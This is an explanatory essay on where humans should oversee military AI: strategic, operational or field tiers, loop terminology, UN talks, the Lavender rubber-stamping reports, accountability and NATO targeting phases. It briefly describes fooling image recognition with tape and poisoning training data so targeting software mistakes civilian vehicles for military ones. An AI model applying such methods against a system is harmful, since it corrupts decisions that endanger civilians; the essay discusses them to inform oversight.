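# At which level of a decision hierarchy should humans oversee AI?

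## What the tiers are and what it means to oversee AI at one of them

Armies, police forces, fire services and most other large organisations that act under pressure divide their decisions among levels. People at the top choose the aims and the rules. People in the middle turn those into plans and share out the work. People at the bottom carry out the plans, and often only they can see where the action happens. AI software now does some of the work at every level. It runs simulations for senior staffs, picks out possible targets in surveillance footage, and steers drones. It also makes mistakes, and no organisation has enough trained people to check everything it produces, so each has to decide where to put the people it has.

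Oversight here means watching an AI system's work with the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. A person who may halt a system but has only four seconds to decide does not oversee it in this sense, and neither does a person who has plenty of time but cannot tell a good output from a bad one.

### Three tiers and one air campaign

An air campaign against a hostile neighbour's missile forces involves decisions at three tiers. At the strategic tier, a government decides to fight the campaign and, with its senior commanders, sets the rules: which kinds of target pilots may attack, how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and whether software may propose targets at all. At the operational tier, a headquarters works out which launchers, depots and radar sites to hit, in what order and with which aircraft. The typical product is a target list. At the field tier, a pilot flies to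 one depot on the list and releases a bomb, or holds back after seeing a school bus at the gate.

Military doctrine divides the levels in about the same way. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1, The Air Force*, the strategic level covers why a conflict occurs and with what means. The operational level covers which courses of action the forces take, in what order and for how long. The tactical level, the military name for the field, covers how they produce the intended effects. All action in war happens at the tactical level, so a bad decision in a capital or a headquarters still does its damage at the depot. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2019) treats the operational level as the link between the other two, without which tactical actions are unlikely to combine to produce the intended strategic result.

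The tiers overlap more than the diagram suggests. Governments set limits on risk, but NATO also tells the operational commander to determine the acceptable level of risk to the force and the mission. According to the British additions to the same doctrine, campaign management must now take place at the strategic level as well as the operational one. So a question such as "how often may the target list be wrong?" does not automatically belong to one tier. People at either of the upper tiers could claim it, or assume that the other tier has dealt with it.

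### What "operational" means depends on who is speaking

The names of the levels are easy to confuse because armies and British emergency services order them differently. From the top down, armies use strategic, operational and tactical, while British emergency services use strategic, tactical and operational, often called gold, silver and bronze. An "operational commander" is therefore a senior planner in an army but works at the scene of the incident in the emergency services.

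| Tier | In the air campaign | Armies call it | British emergency services call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The decision to fight, and the rules | Strategic | Strategic (gold) |
| Operational | The target list | Operational | Tactical (silver) |
| Field | The single strike | Tactical | Operational (bronze) |

JESIP (2018), the programme that gives Britain's emergency services common rules for working together, warns soldiers who help at civil emergencies that civil agencies rank the tiers in a different order from UK and NATO doctrine. As a result, when the British army helps with a flood, the military's tactical commander, usually a brigade commander, may work from the civil Strategic Co-ordinating Group. The College of Policing's *Command structures* (2013) also cautions that other agencies may rank the three words differently.

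The same police guidance describes what each tier does. The gold commander sets the strategy and the limits on tactics but should not make tactical decisions. Silver commanders coordinate the tactical response within that strategy, and bronze commanders each run a group of resources for an area or a specific task. These roles are not tied to rank, and a small incident may not need all of them. There may be no silver commander in the opening minutes. Under JESIP's *Response Structure*, first responders are responsible for tactics until the scale of the incident is clear. A tier is therefore a kind of decision, and one person can be responsible for two tiers at once.

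Calling the lowest tier "field" removes half the confusion. The other half goes if "operational" keeps its military sense, the middle.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussions of human control of AI refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person supervising it steps in. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits to use the system, but do not approve its individual actions.

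Writers use these terms differently. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name the same three approaches, but *Human Agency and Oversight*, the part of the guidelines that defines them, includes intervention during the system's design in "on the loop". Military writers usually use the term more narrowly, for an operator who can override a machine that is already running. An engineer who adjusts a model a year before anyone uses it is on the loop in the European sense but not in the military one. The European guidelines also acknowledge that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

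*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the forms of oversight to risk. It assigns on-the-loop supervision to low-risk uses, such as software that processes reports of minor side effects in a drug trial, and in-the-loop approval to medium- and high-risk ones. Its example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions of safety risks in a trial. By the definitions above, that researcher is in the loop. If specialists use these labels differently, people told to "keep a human in the loop" may also interpret the order differently.

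None of these forms of oversight is tied to a particular tier. At the operational tier, a staff officer at headquarters can approve each entry on the target list before it goes out to a squadron, the software can send entries straight out while the officer strikes off the bad ones, or the headquarters can decide which data and types of target the software may use and then let it run. In the field, a drone crew can likewise confirm each shot, watch and abort, or set an area and a time limit before launch. Heads of state can also be in the loop. A 2024 White House framework barred U.S. agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

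That example comes from DiNapoli (2026), a U.S. Army lawyer. *The End of the Loop* argues for abandoning the phrase altogether, largely because a person's place depends on how one draws the loop. If the relevant process is driving a car with adaptive cruise control, the driver who switches the system on and off is in the loop. If the process is keeping a speed and a following distance, the driver only watches, and is on the loop. It is similarly unclear whether a pilot is in the loop when directing the drone wingman that the U.S. Air Force is developing. The pilot, in a crewed aircraft, gives an order and the uncrewed drone carries it out. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

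DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt a standard of "meaningful human control" instead, which people would exercise by various means at different stages of a system's development and use. A rule can remove much of the ambiguity without going that far, by naming the tier and the action. For example, "an officer at headquarters approves each entry on the list" leaves little room for argument about where in the process the human acts. DiNapoli's other complaint is serious and would still apply, because the phrase that "meaningful human control" would replace sets no standard for how good the human involvement has to be.

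### Software that advises and software that acts

A decision-support system sorts, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. It may describe a situation, predict what an enemy will do next, or propose a target and a weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) contrasts these systems with autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them.

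An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomy is mainly a problem at the field tier, because autonomous weapons operate during the attack itself. Decision support is a problem at all three tiers because it can be used at any point from the choice of goals to the damage assessment afterwards.

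The same system can fall on either side of the line between them, depending on its mode. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that which kind of system it is depends partly on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command over it. A person can also formally make a decision while having almost no influence on it. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reports concern that the people who decide may become "rubber stamps", especially when a battle moves fast.

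AI at the strategic tier is the hardest to document. It includes wargame simulations of how an adversary might respond, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of such uses as of September 2024. In June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun still thought that AI help with the overarching goals of a targeting effort was probably more an aspiration than a reality. The operational tier has a much clearer example in Project Maven, a U.S. military programme that began in 2017 and uses computer vision to pick out possible targets in drone footage and other data. Analysts used to go through such footage by hand, and by 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of it. At the tactical tier, one example is the drone wingman, which could be used for air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance.

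American policy has focused on the weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the definitions in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Software that helps to write the target list does not fit easily into those definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a rewrite, but grants that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

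In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) read the directive as requiring human involvement in every operational engagement. In the U.S. Department of Defense's looser summary, designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapons, and everyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon, or operates it, has a duty of care. This gives every tier some responsibility but doesn't specify how much of the checking each one does.

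### Two kinds of error, and a bias that feeds both

A wrong action, or false positive, is acting when one should not, as when a bomb hits a depot that became a clinic two years earlier. A missed threat, or false negative, is failing to act when one should, as when a launcher never gets onto the target list and then fires. Extra checks usually reduce wrong actions but add some delay, which can lead to missed threats.

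An officer in the loop who does nothing stops the strike, while an officer on the loop who does nothing lets it go ahead. An overloaded person therefore tends to miss threats when in the loop and to allow wrong actions when on the loop.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. For example, an officer might approve the clinic because the software marked it as a depot, or ignore a scout's report of a launcher because the screen shows nothing there. Annett and Giordano expect this tendency to grow as systems prove fast and consistent and their users question them less, but they offer only an argument for this, without measurements.

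### Four answers and three disputes

Some would put human overseers in the field and require a human decision on each action. The British air marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, spoke of an expectation under the law of armed conflict that the human at the end of the chain "makes the last assessment". Others would put them at headquarters to oversee plans and target lists, because a single list can lead to hundreds of strikes. A third group prefers the strategic tier, where leaders can set what a system may do and how many errors of each kind they will tolerate before withdrawing it. Annett and Giordano observe that human authority already moves in this direction, towards design and authorisation, as autonomy grows, and they worry that responsibility blurs in the process. The remaining option is to divide oversight so that people at each tier check what they can see best. Armies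 have a model for this in mission command, in which superiors state the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates choose the method.

People who hold these views may well agree about what matters. They part company over facts, and over three in particular.

The tiers differ in which errors people can catch. The pilot can see the bus at the gate but not the age of the database entry that sent the aircraft there, while an analyst at headquarters can check the entry but can't see the bus. The tiers also differ in how far errors usually spread. A misjudgement in one cockpit affects one strike, while a bad rule for building lists affects every list, although a fault in the field could spread just as widely if every drone ran the same software. Finally, people at each tier have different amounts of time and attention for checking. A pilot may have seconds for one target, and a headquarters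 may have hours for a list of a thousand. A minister may have weeks but little idea of how the software works.

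## The case for a human decision on each action in the field

Many soldiers, lawyers and campaigners think an AI system should never use force until a person close to the action has approved that particular use. They want the pilot at the depot gate, or someone in a similar position, to have the final say, even though the pilot has less time to think than anyone else involved in the strike.

Supporters of a human decision on each action give three main reasons. People in the field can see things that no database contains. They are also the last people who can stop a mistake, whoever made it. And when one person decides on each use of force, it is clear afterwards who was responsible. Sometimes only some of these reasons apply. A pilot above thick cloud can't see the target, but can still turn back and is still responsible for any bomb they drop.

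### What people at the scene can see

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) defends human judgement with the story of a decision he got wrong while leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

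This story is an odd basis for a case for human judgement, since the human had air support, radios and elite troops and still got it wrong. Ramos grants that software might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them. He would welcome software that informs the person in charge, but he opposes software that makes the decision, because fighting on the ground depends on reading what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. In his account, soldiers work this out from behaviour and context, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

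Ramos limits the claim, accepting that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse with a target. A navy could therefore agree with everything he says about streets and still let a ship's guns fire at incoming missiles without a human command.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that AI "structurally" cannot replace human judgement in close combat, however much data and computing power it gets. Such forecasts about AI have often been wrong, and his argument doesn't need this one. The school bus at the gate is missing from the database because it arrived four minutes ago, and no improvement to the database will add it in time. Someone or something at the scene has to notice it. Whether that should be a person depends on whether people or software interpret the scene better, which could change as the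 software improves and could differ between a street and the sea.

People in the field cannot always see the target either. Ramos based his order on what his snipers and machine gunners told him.

### The last chance to stop

The second reason comes from law. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Often this becomes apparent only at the end, to the people carrying out the attack.

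Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, made a more technical version of the argument in April 2026. Older automated weapons follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace. Newer systems learn their rules from data, and they can give confident wrong answers when conditions differ from those in the data. ARI's example is Project Maven, the American target-recognition programme. Its training images came from the Middle East, and it was of little use for following refugee movements in Ukraine until the Americans added satellite images of the country. Enemies can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on the stop sign. A person would still recognise the stop sign, so a person who checks each action can catch obvious mistakes that the system misses.

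This works only if the person looks at the target and not just at the system's output. ARI also describes data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the training data so that the system consistently mistakes, say, civilian vehicles for military ones. It concludes that an operator could not detect the corruption in real time. That is true if the operator sees only a red box labelled "military vehicle", but much less true if the operator can see the vehicle itself.

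ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without any delay would be exempt. The five-second minimum comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and extra time adds little after about seven seconds.

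The proposal leaves unclear whether the weapon fires if the operator does nothing during the five seconds. ARI says the rule would make human approval the default, which suggests that the weapon would hold its fire. But it also describes the window as time to "intervene if the machine output is wrong", which suggests that the weapon would fire unless the operator stopped it. A statute would have to settle this, because the operator is in the loop if the weapon must wait for approval, but only on the loop if it can fire without it.

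ARI also argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, because the operator cannot process and override a recommendation in time. A five-second minimum falls well inside that range. ARI answers that the minimum only makes judgement possible, and that good judgement also requires training and better displays. The exemption for defensive systems would probably cover the Patriot missile batteries whose attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 supply much of ARI's evidence.

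The best part of the proposal is that it reverses the burden of proof. At present, an officer who wants to keep a person in the loop has to justify the delay, but under ARI's rule, an officer who wants to remove the person would have to justify that to Congress on the record. The rule would shift the burden even if five seconds were the wrong number.

In many cases, requiring a human decision would not slow an attack much, either. ARI quotes Paul Scharre, an American specialist on autonomous weapons, who points out that the human only has to authorise the target, not steer the weapon. The requirement is harder to meet when enemy jamming cuts a weapon off from its operators. ARI calls this the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a weapon that must wait for permission becomes useless. Mistakes are also most dangerous in this situation, because nobody can call the weapon back.

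### What diplomats mean by human control

The main international forum for the demand for human control is in Geneva, where the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Campaigners there ask for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) ties this to the third reason for a decision in the field, arguing that people can bear meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans autonomously, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

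The negotiating texts call for human control, but not for human approval of every shot. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should provide this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters and that people can deactivate it in good time. A human should assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.

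None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. The draft covers weapons that by definition attack without an operator's intervention, so requiring approval would amount to banning them. People set most of the listed limits before launch, often from positions well above the weapon crew. The draft mostly describes what the first section calls a human in command.

Several governments wanted to keep the form of human control open. Türkiye's delegate said the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control matters but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The expert group had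 adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. By then the wording had become "control and human judgment". Greece accepted this because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

The case for a human decision on each action has firmer support when the target is a person. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest. Under such a ban, a human would have to choose every human target, though that person could be at a headquarters. The ICRC (2026) also urged states to keep the expert group's definition of these weapons as broad as it was in the July draft of the group's report, since every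 later rule depends on that definition.

The convention's review conference met in November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Two EU diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also opposed binding rules.

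*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of negotiations from the point of view of an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later, on Saturday, November 21. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

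Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while conceding that people could view it positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, in the ICRC's summary, its president insisted to the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put hostilities beyond human control. In practice, Russia's preference will prevail until at least 2028, with each government choosing its own form of human control. Governments that want a person to approve each attack will have to write that rule themselves.

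### Approval without a decision

A rule of that kind may achieve little if the person who approves has nothing left to decide. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who has studied how armed forces select targets, illustrates this with an F-16 pilot on a planned mission. Hours or days earlier, other people picked the target, reviewed its legality, estimated the damage and chose the weapon. The pilot flies to the release point and drops a guided bomb on the coordinates supplied, perhaps without seeing the target. Nobody would call the aircraft an autonomous weapon, yet the pilot made few of the decisions that determined who would die. Ekelhof concludes that human control is spread across the whole targeting process, and that looking only at the moment of release misses most of it.

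Defenders of field approval can rightly answer that a pilot who sees the bus can still hold back, which no one at headquarters can do on the pilot's behalf. The value of this veto depends, though, on cloud, altitude and sensors. It may save thirty children on a clear day with a good camera, but through cloud the pilot is checking little more than whether the aircraft has reached the right point in the sky.

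During Israel's war in Gaza, human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" for a system called Lavender, according to an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Lavender rated how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to armed groups. Abraham relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, who spoke anonymously. They said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew from a sample check that about a tenth of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

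The Israeli army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal criteria.

The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Reviewers could have spent twenty seconds on each name even though the rules required independent checks. If the officers are right, the reviewers checked only that the target was male. That check would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a fighter, but it would miss the most likely error, a man wrongly identified as a fighter, such as a teacher with the same name as one.

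Lavender is only indirect evidence about the field, because its reviewers worked in intelligence, far from any target. But it shows that approving items one by one can become a formality at any level. Patience and better working conditions would not have helped those reviewers if their superiors expected an answer in twenty seconds.

ARI similarly concludes that supervisors on the loop end up rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. It proposes to repair the check by giving supervisors a minimum amount of time, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, training in how the system fails, and superiors who expect them to question it. Removing a weak check does not by itself make anything safer. Even the twenty-second review would have spared some of the women whom the software had marked by mistake.

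Even so, there is a case for abolishing a check that reviewers carry out without real scrutiny. It allows an organisation to say that a human approved every strike, which can reduce the pressure to test the software or tighten the rules. Commanders may also accept a less reliable target list if they believe someone will check it carefully later. Defenders of field approval therefore have to show that reviewers sometimes refuse strikes and that their refusals are often right. Without figures showing this, human approval of each strike is weak evidence of control.

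### When the operator knows no more than the machine

Suppose the person approving each action has enough time and takes the job seriously, but has only the same video feed and map as the software. That person may catch an obvious blunder, such as the taped road sign, but won't learn from the feed or the map that the building changed hands two years ago. If the software is also better at interpreting the feed, the person may make things worse by overruling it.

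The usual reply is to give people in the field better information. The expert group's draft in Geneva asked states for understandable interfaces and for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. Ramos wants software that flags contradictions between sources. His own firefight shows that the kind of information matters. Every input agreed, so one more observer with a scope would probably have agreed too. A reliable display of the other Rangers' positions would have helped more, because it would have added information that his snipers could not see.

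This reply is correct but incomplete. If a guard cannot see the door, that is a reason to move the guard or install a camera, not to leave the door unguarded. But sending information to an operator in the field requires a radio link, which the enemy may jam, and attention, which a crew under fire may not have. When the link fails, nobody can give the operator better information, and the choice is between keeping the weapon on the ground and launching it within limits that someone set beforehand.

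The reply also removes part of the reason for putting the decision in the field. If headquarters has the age of a database entry that the operator needs, an analyst there could check the entry before the aircraft takes off. There is no obvious reason to leave that check to a pilot flying at 500 knots. The person in the field would then check only what can't be found out elsewhere, such as the bus, the ambulances in the yard, or the white flag. That is a narrower job than approving the whole strike, and people are more likely to do it well.

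### Who answers for a strike

Supporters of field approval often treat responsibility as their strongest argument, because a machine cannot stand trial, feel shame or lose its commission. The expert group's draft states that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and that states must ensure individual accountability. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, said in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint that governments still disagree about the laws of war. Some think the duties those laws place on states and individuals are enough, while others see gaps that new rules should fill.

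Command responsibility is the oldest legal tool for holding people further up the hierarchy liable. It can make superiors liable for crimes that their subordinates commit, even if the superiors did not order them. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known about it or had reason in the circumstances to know, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

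The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to AI because it requires a crime by a subordinate. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and the law does not treat a drone as capable of either. If an autonomous drone kills a family at a well and no person meant it to, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. Human Rights Watch made this argument in a 2015 report, *Mind the Gap*, and cited it as a reason to ban autonomous weapons.

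Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, had already proposed a solution to this problem in 2013. He argued that the person who decides to use an autonomous weapon is directly responsible for that decision, as with any other weapon. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market, knowing that it cannot tell fighters from civilians, is guilty even if no subordinate is, because sending the drone is itself a crime.

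Criminal law will usually not reach a commander who had good reason to trust the system and turned out to be wrong. Requiring a human decision on each strike would not change this, since a pilot who makes an honest mistake about a target normally commits no crime either. Ramos answered to his commander, and there is no suggestion that he belonged in court. Field approval does guarantee that someone has to explain the decision and may face discipline for it. That is worth having, but campaigners who speak of closing an "accountability gap" sometimes seem to promise more.

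Command responsibility suggests that oversight belongs higher in the hierarchy. It applies to people who have effective control and the means of knowing what goes wrong, and "should have known" implies a duty to find out. A commander whose unit uses targeting software should therefore collect reports of its errors. If the reports show that it keeps mistaking clinics for depots and the commander changes nothing, the failure is the commander's, even though a pilot approved each strike.

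Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the opposite danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. That person is usually the one nearest to the accident and may have had little control over it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had minutes to work out what was happening. Much of the public discussion focused on pilot error.

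The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits the same description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This is a better example than one with a blameless driver, because it shows that a real fault by the nearest person can draw attention away from larger ones.

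Elish's idea turns the third reason for field approval into an objection, because the name attached to each strike may be the wrong one. An organisation can even benefit from this, since a junior officer to approve strikes costs less than a properly tested system. The pilot over the clouds and the reviewer with twenty seconds could both easily be blamed for decisions that others made. To avoid this, the person in the field must have enough time and information to judge, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. Where an army cannot provide these, it should move the check to someone who has them and record the decision under that person's name.

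Michael Santoro, who argues for building control into a system's design, offers an alternative to blaming a single party. Designers, buyers and commanders can each answer in proportion to their fault. In the case of the depot that had become a clinic, an analyst may have left the database entry unchanged for two years. The company may have known that its software gave old entries too much weight, and the agency that bought it may have skipped the tests that would have shown this. A commander may have allowed twenty seconds per target. The pilot may have seen ambulances in the yard and released the bomb anyway, or may have seen nothing. An inquiry can weigh each fault separately without excusing the others.

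Civil courts routinely divide blame in this way, but the division is hard to enforce in war. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988 that military contractors are generally not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A designer may therefore be partly to blame morally but not legally liable. Supporters of field approval can also object that if twelve people share the blame, none of them will feel it much, while a single officer who must say yes or no is likely to feel it strongly.

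Good records would meet part of that objection. ARI proposes that every military AI system come with a document listing the gaps in its training data, the conditions in which it has passed tests, and the uses for which it should not be fielded. A commander who then fielded the system for one of those excluded uses would have a specific, dated fault to answer for. Under Santoro's approach, an organisation would place oversight wherever a serious fault can begin, which includes earlier stages as well as the field. The pilot would be responsible for ignoring the ambulances, and the people who kept the database for letting it go out of date.

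## The case for overseeing plans and target lists at the operational tier

Most of the faults behind the strike on the clinic occurred before the pilot took off. If a staff officer had looked into the outdated database entry on Tuesday, the pilot would not have had to notice ambulances on Thursday. This is the main argument for placing the decisive human check at the operational tier.

Headquarters staff also see many actions side by side. Suppose a plan includes strikes on three bridges that carry supplies to the front. Each strike looks acceptable on its own, but together they cut a town off from its only hospital. Only the staff see all three bridges on one map, since each pilot sees one bridge and the minister sees a line about supply routes. The staff are also best placed to notice when forty entries on a target list depend on a single informant.

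Finally, headquarters staff usually have more time than a pilot to study a target, and their analysts can spend months on one oil refinery. Supporters of oversight at this tier have to show that staff will still have that time once software speeds up the work.

### How a building becomes a target

NATO chooses targets in six phases, which overlap and often loop back. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes them using the alliance's 2015 doctrine and conversations with more than fifty planners, intelligence officers, lawyers and commanders. Before the first phase, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. The Council passes these sets to a joint force commander, who runs the campaign.

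In phase 1 the commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks. If the aims are vague, the staff can lose sight of them in the daily rush. Ekelhof quotes American doctrine, which calls the result "blind target servicing".

Phase 2, which produces the target list, has five parts. The first is analysis, in which the staff studies how an enemy system works and which parts it depends on. This analysis can take many months and require outside experts. The best target in an air defence network may be an ordinary relay station that every launcher needs. Bombing the wrong part of a refinery may start a huge fire and wreck a plant that the country will need after the war. Analysts should ideally begin in peacetime, but NATO finds it politically awkward to study the weak points of a country it is not fighting. In the Balkans, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against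 Islamic State, member states ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks.

Next, analysts vet the target by checking whether the intelligence is correct and whether the target still serves the enemy as recorded in its file. The clinic needed this check. Vetting also goes out of date. Insurgents may use a hospital as a command post one week and leave the next, and local people may then move back in. A strike based on the first week's vetting would be a disaster, even though the vetting was correct at the time.

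Validation covers broader questions. The staff asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the law of war and the rules of engagement allow the strike, whether the place is politically or culturally sensitive, what harm civilians might suffer, and what happens if nobody attacks the target. The staff also checks that the strike will not interfere with another operation, such as a patrol in the next street. Only the question about not attacking concerns missed threats, and the staff can ask it only about targets that someone has already found.

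The air, land, maritime and special operations commands then nominate validated targets for a master list, which does not itself authorise strikes. In the last part, prioritisation, a working group reviews the targets several times and presents them to a coordination board, which includes the commander, legal and political advisers, and representatives of the commands and member states. The commander approves each target, or rejects or suspends it, for example because the intelligence is insufficient. Approved targets go on the prioritised list, together with a proposed means of attack and any restrictions.

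In phase 3 the staff picks the weapons and estimates the harm to civilians and their property. In phase 4 the commander gives final approval and assigns targets to units. In phase 5 the units plan and fly their missions, repeating much of the earlier work in more detail. Most debates about autonomous weapons concern this phase. Phase 6 is an assessment of whether the strikes worked and were lawful, and the results feed back into phase 1.

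One Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. That is a rough personal estimate, but even if the true share were half that, the pilot would still make only a small part of the decision.

This describes deliberate targeting. When a launcher appears unexpectedly, the staff goes through the same steps much faster and loses most of its time advantage.

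### Where software comes in

AI entered this process through phase 2. In 2018 American analysts spent about 80 percent of their time watching drone footage, counting what they saw and typing it into spreadsheets, and they still got through only 10 to 15 percent of the material. Project Maven's first job was to take over some of the watching. Ekelhof argues that this kind of software, though it has no weapon attached, can influence a strike as much as a weapon does, because it affects what analysts see and how it is labelled. An officer who sees a figure on a roof labelled "combatant" starts with a different assumption than one who sees the label "person".

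AI has since moved into other phases. In the policy note *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025), a scholar of the law of war, finds that AI is used mainly in target development, the analysis of weapons and their effects, and the missions themselves. Each use needs a different human check.

| Phase | What software can do | What a human check would examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | Take the commander's intent as an input to planning | Whether the software's version of the aims matches what the commander meant |
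| 2. Target development | Search footage and other data, label objects, suggest targets | The age and origin of the evidence, and what the building is for today |
| 3. Weapons and effects | Match weapons to targets, estimate damage and civilian deaths | How many people the estimate assumes are inside, and at what hour |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Rank options and draft courses of action | Which options the software left out, and the combined effect of the list |
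| 5. Mission | Track the target and pass on updates | What has changed since approval |
| 6. Assessment | Help to judge damage from images | Whether people on the ground report the same thing |

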